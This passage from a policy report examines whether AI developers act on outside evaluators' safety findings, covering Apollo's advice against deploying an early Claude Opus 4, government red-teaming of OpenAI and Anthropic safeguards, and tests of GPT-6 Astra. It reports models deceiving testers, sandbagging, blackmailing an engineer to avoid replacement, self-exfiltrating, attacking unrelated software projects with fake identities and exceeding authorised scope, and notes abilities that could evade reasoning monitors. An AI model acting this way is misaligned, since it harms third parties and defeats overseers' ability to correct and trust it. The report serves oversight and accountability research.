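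The GAO report is a clearer example of a finding that reached policymakers. MeriTalk reported that when the GAO released it in November 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, promised an early hearing on the dangers AI poses to the country's security and infrastructure. She also called on Congress to pass legislation. A hearing can put pressure on companies, but it doesn't oblige them to fix anything.

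It is also hard to tell how much the finding changed Hassan's plans, because she had requested the audit herself and was evidently already worried. The GAO didn't report which platform produced which detailed result, and it agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. Senators can therefore use the results as evidence of a general problem, but not to decide which company most needs to improve.

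Sometimes lawmakers pass a law first and an evaluator then tests companies against it. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT had failed tests tied to three requirements of Adam's Law, a California statute on crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age checks. The organisation had sponsored the law and OpenAI had endorsed it. The law takes effect in July 2027, which gives companies several months to act on such a finding first.

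### How much companies have promised

A low response rate may partly reflect how little companies have promised to do. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including one to let both staff and outsiders attack their models to find faults. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each of 16 signatories in documents the companies had released by the end of 2024.

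The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

This study has the same limitation as the Belfer Center's. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found insufficient public documentation, and they point out that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing proof. Describing in detail how a company protects its model weights may help a thief, so the 17% probably understates what companies do to protect them. Companies have less apparent reason to hide that they let outsiders test their models.

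The main gap on outside advice is in the commitments themselves. The 30 indicators quote the White House text directly, and none of them measures whether a company fixed the faults that testers found. A company could score full marks for outside testing even if it ignored every result. The researchers recommend that future commitments include accountability measures, such as a public report, six months after a company makes its commitments, on what it did for each one and whether the commitments changed its behavior. If companies also reported this way on outside findings, readers would have much better evidence of evaluators' influence.

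Later promises had similar problems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for assessing severe risks by February 2025. Ten had not publicly met every part of the promise by the deadline, according to The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that gave no company a grade above B-.

Researchers have also scored 12 of the resulting safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them.

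This vagueness also affects the Belfer Center count, because Casper and his colleagues used the frameworks to decide which findings were adverse. A reader can check whether a finding crosses a precise threshold, but when a framework refers only to severe harm, the researchers have to use more of their own judgement, and the company can more easily argue that the finding didn't call for a response.

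Companies can also change their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its comparatively established framework, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. But WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that no company scored above a C+ and that the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. A weaker framework could make the response rate look better. If new thresholds removed 50 unanswered findings from the 179, the rate would rise from 14% to 19% with no additional fixes. Anyone who repeats the study should therefore judge old and new findings by the same thresholds.

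### Models without published safety results

Companies' responses can be counted only if they are public, and many developers publish very little about the safety of particular models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result for the specific model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Just nine releases (1.1%) had results available by launch. Results for the other 22 came too late to inform decisions to adopt the model on its first day.

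SemiAnalysis accepted results on matters such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to attack and dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure that did not meet the definition.

The 3.6% figure probably makes Chinese developers look more secretive than a count of their main models would. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the total includes 116 research models and 741 models for products, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company tests one model thoroughly and releases it in ten sizes, it may get credit for only one of the ten. Companies also name and divide their releases differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using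 the percentages to rank companies by safety.

The report gives no comparable figures for American developers, so it can't show how far ahead they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do publish safety reports for some major releases. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together, a finding that doesn't depend on how one counts versions.

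Disclosure is also poor for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents. Of these, 23 had no published data from outside tests, and 25 had no published internal safety results. Only four had their own system cards, so the developers of the other 26 have no agent-specific card in which to report fixing a fault that an outsider found.

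A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests and acted on them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk that Chinese developers must run a battery of tests and submit them to regulators. In 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules and the first approvals. But most of the testing effort goes into political and social content, so regulators may learn little from these private tests about whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

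## Case reports: what changed after outside advice

A count of public responses leaves out most of the events between a warning and a release. For a few models, companies and evaluators have published enough for readers to follow those events and ask whether the company would have acted the same way without the advice.

### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo's advice against deployment

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception, to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed and deceived at very high rates and advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025).

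In such tests, the model gets a goal and then learns something that puts the goal in conflict with its developers' wishes. The testers check whether it yields, objects openly or deceives them.

Apollo reported that the snapshot

- deceived strategically more than any frontier model it had studied before, and subverted its developers' intentions more proactively
- sometimes stuck to its deception when testers asked follow-up questions
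- could underperform on purpose to avoid withdrawal
- tried in some runs to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself

Apollo thought that these last attempts would probably have failed in practice. It also found that the snapshot was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models, and did not think it could cause a catastrophe while scheming. Apollo therefore based its advice much more on how often the snapshot deceived people than on how much damage it could do.

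Anthropic replied that the findings "largely mirrored" what it had already seen internally. It thought they arose mainly, though not only, because the snapshot was still far too obedient to harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. With such a prompt, early versions would advise on terrorist attacks or try to buy fentanyl on a simulated black market. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset but also had to make several other changes to the training.

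The retraining seems to have fixed this fault. In one test, Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. After the retraining, an attacker usually needed both a harmful system prompt and a long "prefill", text the attacker writes as the beginning of the model's answer.

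### Objections to Apollo's set-up and to the missing retest

Anthropic objected that most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It also objected that the scenarios had artificial details, such as a business called "SocialMedia Co.", which made the absolute level of risk uncertain.

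Both are good objections to an estimate of how often the model would deceive people in normal use, but they are weaker against the comparison with other models. If earlier models went through similar scenarios, toy company names can't easily explain why this one deceived so much more, and Anthropic called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning". An aggressive system prompt is also fairly plausible, because businesses write their own prompts and some will surely tell an agent to hit a target whatever happens.

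Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model. It had run similar scenarios with its own automated audit tool, and based on these it believed that the final model behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". A commenter on Garrison Lovely's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), called it a "strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such advice and then not rehire it for the final evaluations. The commenter liked the system card overall, however, and thought that other companies behaved far worse.

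Anthropic should have repeated the tests for two reasons. First, it attributed the findings "largely but not entirely" to the obedience problem, so fixing that problem might have left some of the deception in place. Second, when a model follows almost any harmful instruction, testers will attribute most of its bad behaviour to that, and they can see smaller faults only after the developer has fixed the obedience problem.

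The second reason is that Anthropic's own results on the final model were mixed. In one scenario, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails stated that the replacement shared its values, the final model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, and it took opportunities for blackmail more often than earlier models did. In another scenario, the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, and it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour largely persisted.

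These scenarios were as artificial as Apollo's. Anthropic had deliberately left the model no way to improve its odds of survival except blackmail. The scenarios also differed from Apollo's, so the results don't refute Anthropic's belief about Apollo's tests. But they show that the final model behaved worse than its predecessors in some extreme situations, which makes that belief less safe to accept without a test.

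Apollo didn't think even the bad snapshot could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic published the damaging findings where its competitors could read them. This is a reasonable defence of the release, but it doesn't explain why there was no retest. Apollo had already built the tests, and in 2026 it needed only three days to examine GPT-6 Astra.

### How much credit Apollo can claim

Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo tested, so in a narrow sense it followed the advice. But developers don't normally plan to release an early snapshot, and Anthropic had already seen the problem. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the repairs to Apollo in its account of them, so they would probably not count as a documented response under the Belfer Center's definition. The warning may have given the repairs a higher priority or persuaded doubters inside the company, but no public evidence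 shows either.

The advice also covered internal use. Anthropic does not say in its discussion of the test whether its staff kept using the snapshot, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed that part of the advice.

Apollo deserves more credit for disclosure. Readers got a blunt summary in Apollo's own words, including advice that a company could easily have left out.

Other outsiders may have had more influence on the same release. Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which requires stronger safeguards and security than the company had used before. It did so because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several outside red-teamers had reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had previously tested. Anthropic cites both their reports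 and its own tests in explaining the decision, so outsiders can't tell how much the red-teamers' reports mattered.

Anthropic also treated snapshots differently in the two areas. To choose the safety level, it compiled scores from all snapshots, so an alarming biology result from an early version could lead to tighter safeguards on the final one. But it treated Apollo's deception result as out of date once it had retrained the model. This is partly reasonable, because further training can remove a tendency to deceive more easily than it can remove knowledge of biology. But it means advice based on a model's behaviour can quickly lose its influence if nobody repeats the test.

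### Repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that CAISI and AISI had found in their safeguards. Both companies explicitly credited these evaluators with improvements, which Anthropic had not done for Apollo.

CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf, to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked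 about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

AISI's work with OpenAI was slower and covered more ground. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it continued through the products' release in July and August. AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers, the automated filters for harmful content.

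Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testing of the company's classifiers, including tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The testers found some weaknesses before deployment and others afterwards. When they found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks instead of blocking only that one.

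| Testers | Weakness, in general terms | Reported response | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could give an attacker control | Fixed | One business day |
| AISI | More than a dozen problems with OpenAI's biological safeguards | Some fixes to the product, enforcement and classifiers | None given |
| CAISI and AISI | False statements that got past Anthropic's classifiers | Patched | None given |
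| CAISI and AISI | A universal jailbreak that avoided Anthropic's detection | Redesigned safeguards | None given |
| CAISI and AISI | Disguised or fragmented harmful requests to Anthropic's models | Better detection and filtering | None given |
| CAISI and AISI | A jailbreak that an automated system had refined | Work still under way in September 2025 | None given |

OpenAI described the results of "some" of AISI's reports but didn't state how many of the problems it had fixed. Anthropic didn't separate CAISI's findings from AISI's, or specify which findings came before release. The one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is impressive, but we can infer little from it about how long the other repairs took.

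### Who confirmed the repairs

Both government bodies publicly endorsed the companies' accounts, but neither published its own check of each repair. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". Both refer readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

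OpenAI reported AISI's opinion that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans so that the testers could continue, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. Even with the stronger safeguards, AISI could still find universal attacks.

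The endorsements are still some evidence that the repairs were real. AISI and CAISI knew what they had reported and could have tested the repaired systems, and a company that falsely claimed a repair would risk embarrassment in front of two governments. But both bodies also had reasons to be generous, since they depend on voluntary access and benefit from evidence that their work is useful.

These are probably the best public examples of outside findings changing a frontier system. The companies named the testers, described specific weaknesses and connected them to the changes they made. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also required an unusual combination of skills in ordinary computer security and machine learning, so OpenAI might not have found it soon on its own. Other researchers or a bug bounty programme might have found some of the weaknesses eventually, but repairing them earlier is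 still useful.

Companies also had much stronger reasons to act on these reports than Anthropic had to act on Apollo's advice. A demonstrated attack gives engineers something specific to reproduce and fix, and users hardly notice the repair. Following advice not to deploy a model could cost a company months of revenue. AISI also had continuing access, so it could attack OpenAI's safeguards again after each round of changes. Apollo never had the chance to retest Opus 4 in this way.

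However, neither company reported that the findings had delayed or stopped a launch. OpenAI released both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while AISI was still testing, and CAISI was attacking a version of ChatGPT Agent that customers could already use. The work shows that outsiders can improve the safeguards on a model the company has already decided to release, but not that they can change that decision.

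### What outsiders found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with far more published outside testing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested the model before its public release. Apollo tested a near-final version. Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could turn the model against its user. SecureBio tested the model on biology, but in less time than it had planned.

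OpenAI published summaries of results from AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan on 3 September, the day the release began. The main ones in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) were:

| Evaluator | Behaviour tested | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks outside the assigned task, in simulation | 60 of 499 runs (12%) | No figure in the card |
| AISI | The same, with internet access explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) | No figure in the card |
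| AISI | Following instructions about the form of its own reasoning | 93% of samples | 48% of samples |
| Apollo | Falsifying data in a simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) | 36 of 100 runs (36%) |
| Gray Swan | Obeying hidden malicious instructions within 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% |

AISI designed the test of attacks outside the task after real incidents in which models attacked open-source software projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything that Astra's tools returned, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. In some runs, Astra attacked projects unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities, and it made honest contributions to win the maintainers' trust before contributing malicious code.

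Astra often mentioned the limits of the exercise in its reasoning before breaking them. It frequently requested the user's permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking real targets, so that explanation may be too reassuring.

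The finding is especially valuable because OpenAI's own test of a similar question had found no problem with Astra. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. AISI got a different result with another temptation, which shows that an outside test can reveal a behaviour even after the developer has looked for something very similar.

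AISI also looked at whether a monitor could catch Astra misbehaving. Developers often monitor a model by having a second model read its written reasoning, which works less well if the first model can shape that reasoning or do without it. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would. This was useful confirmation for OpenAI but can't have been its only source of warning, because its own tests had shown the same trend. In those tests, on reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

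Apollo found a low rate of falsified data. It did not consider this substantial evidence that Astra was aligned or misaligned, because the testing period was short and, at the highest effort setting, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples.

### When the Astra results became public

The system card available on 3 September showed that Astra had attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation, but didn't include its predecessor's results on the same test. AISI published fuller results on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The card's figure for Astra was 12%, but the two figures may come from different versions of the test, so the higher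 one doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI understated the problem.

OpenAI wrote at the top of the card that Astra was "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this was true on most of the published measures. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, for instance, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AISI's test, however, Astra did several times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers did not learn this until 25 days after the release began.

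OpenAI revised its card on 9 September, adding a warning that an absence of failures in its tests did not prove that the model would behave reliably elsewhere. It also advised readers to weigh the tests against the remaining failures and the limits of monitoring. AISI's results would have been a good reason for this change, but OpenAI did not attribute it to AISI or anyone else.

### Whose evidence limited access to Astra

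OpenAI put its tightest restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities. It first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to expand access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The wider release was also gradual, with Astra first limited to businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

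The restrictions on hacking followed from OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal.

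OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating on 1 September, describes the evidence for it. Astra scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

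OpenAI named no outside evaluator in its explanation of the rating, though the experts may have included outsiders. The security company Irregular also tested Astra on realistic attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial improvements at every level of difficulty except the highest, where Astra solved nothing. This broadly supports OpenAI's view that the model's abilities had increased sharply, but it doesn't show that Irregular's results led to the limits on access.

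The delays before the release also had other causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and kept a large training run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. OpenAI attributes the pause to this incident and says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

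Outsiders' findings had a less visible effect. OpenAI deployed Astra with a system that watches for unauthorised actions and can stop them. This partly addresses the risk that AISI described, but OpenAI modelled the system on the one it already used internally. AISI also found that summaries of Astra's reasoning were often missing during its tests, with up to 80% absent in long simulated hacking tasks. It warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after release. OpenAI published the finding but did not announce a fix alongside it.

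OpenAI's system card reports findings from tests by AISI, Apollo and Gray Swan, but no recommendations. These evaluators may have advised OpenAI privately, or OpenAI may have drawn its own conclusions. Outsiders know that OpenAI released the model after receiving some worrying results, but not whether it rejected advice to wait. Opus 4 is easier to judge because Anthropic published Apollo's recommendation.

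### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model in the series, to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This change was far bigger than any the companies credited to outsiders in the cases above, and the reported evidence came from OpenAI's own staff. The fault was similar to the one AISI had found in the original Astra. AISI's work may have encouraged OpenAI to test for it more thoroughly, but so may the break-in at Hugging Face, and the report credits neither.

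The contrast may have explanations other than that OpenAI acts only on its own findings. GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded its authority much more often or more dangerously than its predecessor, in which case OpenAI might have made the same decision on an outsider's evidence. Internal teams also have more time with a model and can watch it throughout training, so they will often be the first to find a reason to stop. The contrast does show that a company can withdraw a release without a binding order when it believes the evidence is bad enough.

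### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report

METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Unlike in the other cases, both METR's recommendations and Anthropic's replies are public, so readers can compare what METR asked for with what Anthropic was willing to do.

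The review produced the clearest public exchange of advice and replies, but it came too late to affect the original release decision. Anthropic published the report in October 2025, five months after releasing Claude Opus 4, the main model it covered. A recommendation could still improve Anthropic's argument, its monitoring or its next assessment. But if METR had found the risk unacceptable, Anthropic would have had to withdraw or restrict a model that customers were already using, which is much harder than delaying a release.

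### How publication selects the cases

Companies wrote most of the accounts above and chose which episodes to describe, which can make outside advice look much more effective than it is. Suppose a company receives 40 serious warnings from evaluators, acts on 10 and ignores 30. If it publishes 8 of the cases where it acted and 2 of the cases where it didn't, readers will see it act in 80% of the published cases, although it acted on only 25% of the warnings. The Belfer Center started its count from evaluators' findings rather than companies' success stories, and found a documented response to only about one in seven findings.

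Accounts of the 2025 safeguard repairs are especially open to this bias. Both companies published theirs on the same day, in posts meant to show the value of working with governments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has since cited the work as evidence of "concrete improvements". A weakness that AISI reported and OpenAI left unfixed would not have fit naturally in either account, and publishing it could have helped attackers.

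Opus 4 is a partial exception, since Anthropic published a damaging assessment that it could have kept private. But Anthropic could also report that it had found the main cause of the problem and retrained the model. A company that received the same advice and released the snapshot anyway would have much more to lose from publishing that advice. Cases in which a company overrules an evaluator are therefore likely to be the hardest to find.

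The available cases also depend on which models evaluators can access. ITPro reports that Anthropic gave American testers, but not AISI, early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026. De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had received the model. AISI could not warn about a model it had not seen, so there is no case to study, whatever the model's faults were.

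Selection can also hide evaluators' successes, such as a private warning that stopped the release of an unannounced model. The published cases are good evidence that outsiders can find real faults and get some of them fixed, but we can't infer from them how often a company proceeds despite a serious warning.

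## Time, access and independence in actual evaluations

An evaluator that receives a model a week before launch has little time to find a serious fault, and the developer has even less time to fix it. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, according to a disclosure by SecureBio that NPR reported. SecureBio also reduced the scope of its test. For comparison, it cited AEF-1, an industry standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

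### How much time evaluators get

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions of each test and their own conflicts of interest. SecureBio developed the standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. To follow it, SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safeguards, keeps control of its methods and analysis, and tells readers if its access was insufficient.

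The standard doesn't oblige a developer to provide the time. In the Astra test, its practical effect was to make the shortfall public. The 20-day figure comes from evaluators, who naturally want more time, but AISI similarly estimated several weeks for its own most demanding tests.

Short tests seem to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that, by his estimate, outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Two weeks contain only ten working days, half of what AEF-1 describes. Apollo and AISI had even less time, under a week, to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

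OpenAI had more time to act on advice about a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

SecureBio found that one of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards was much weaker than before. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release versions had refused every request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

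This is one of the clearest public cases in which a model changed between an outside warning and its release. However, the account comes from SecureBio, and OpenAI may have noticed the fault on its own. The practical gain was also smaller than it appears from the percentages, because versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request from the start. The fix helps if someone gets past the classifiers, or if OpenAI turns them off for trusted customers.

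SecureBio reported this fault within five working days, about as long as it had to test GPT-6 Astra. But the release was still 18 days away, which was enough time for OpenAI to change the model and for SecureBio to test it again. An early start may therefore matter more than a long test, at least for faults that are easy to find.

Some of SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol came too late to affect the first release. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given a limited set of organisations access to the model in June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models. OpenAI could still use that result before a wider release.

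### What different levels of access let an evaluator conclude

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. It describes this as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", without specifying what an evaluator should get. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they believe correspond to these terms:

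| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the test can support | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box access (prompts and outputs only) and minimal information | Basic assurance, and discovery of some vulnerabilities | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals) and substantial information | Better estimates of capability, and a more targeted search for weaknesses | A significant jump in capability |
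| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box access (a full view of the internals, and the ability to retrain the model) and comprehensive information | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

This is a proposal by researchers, and the European Commission may interpret its own code differently.

The access levels differ mostly in how far readers can trust a reassuring result. With black-box access, a tester who gets dangerous instructions out of a model has shown that the model can produce them, but one who gets nothing may only have used the wrong prompts. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that a test doesn't detect.

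Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. An evaluator can then see when the model nearly gave the right answer, without running the same question many times and counting successes. White-box access also lets the evaluator retrain the model on a dangerous task or examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. If the model still fails after a serious attempt to retrain it, that is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

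Evaluators also need information about the model they are testing. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and based its main results on one that was "stated to be" representative of the launch version. Without more information, an evaluator has to take the developer's word for this.

The access SecureBio describes for GPT-6.2 Astra was generous by the field's standards, since it included a version with no biological safeguards. But Charnock and colleagues count querying such a version as black-box access, because the tester sees only what the model writes. They suggest AL3 access when a release decision depends on the result, whereas outsiders often get only black-box access, limited information and days to work. By that standard, much of the advice developers receive before a release is based on too little access for the release decision to depend on it.

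Limited access is a weaker objection when an evaluator advises against a release. Deeper access would not have erased the deception that Apollo observed in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It is most valuable when an evaluator finds no problems and the developer wants to treat that result as evidence of safety.

### Why companies keep tests short and access narrow

Security is the strongest reason for companies to limit access. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its classifiers will learn how to get past its safeguards, and an attacker could use those findings if they leaked. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and other details of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

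These risks grow with a model's abilities. When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also planned to give outside testers guidance and security measures for handling riskier capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded AI safety work, expects increasing security requirements to make outside access harder.

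Evaluators also have secrets to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. Like AISI, SecureBio guards against developers preparing a model for its questions. It keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on those than on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't identify individual tasks and train for them.

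Outside tests also take up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up access, supervise it and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A long test may interfere with the release schedule.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage all of this by borrowing practices from other industries. They could give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, log everything the evaluators do, let them read sensitive documents only in a supervised room, and appoint one member of staff to coordinate the test. Some newer technical solutions are less convenient. Secure enclaves, for instance, let an evaluator test a model in a protected computing environment without seeing confidential details about it, but all the parties have to be online at the same time.

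Security is a good reason not to let a small non-profit retrain a frontier model on its own computers. It is a much weaker reason to limit a test to four days, because the same people using the same supervised accounts add little risk in the third week. A longer test mainly delays the release, which a company that fears losing customers to a competitor has an obvious reason to avoid.

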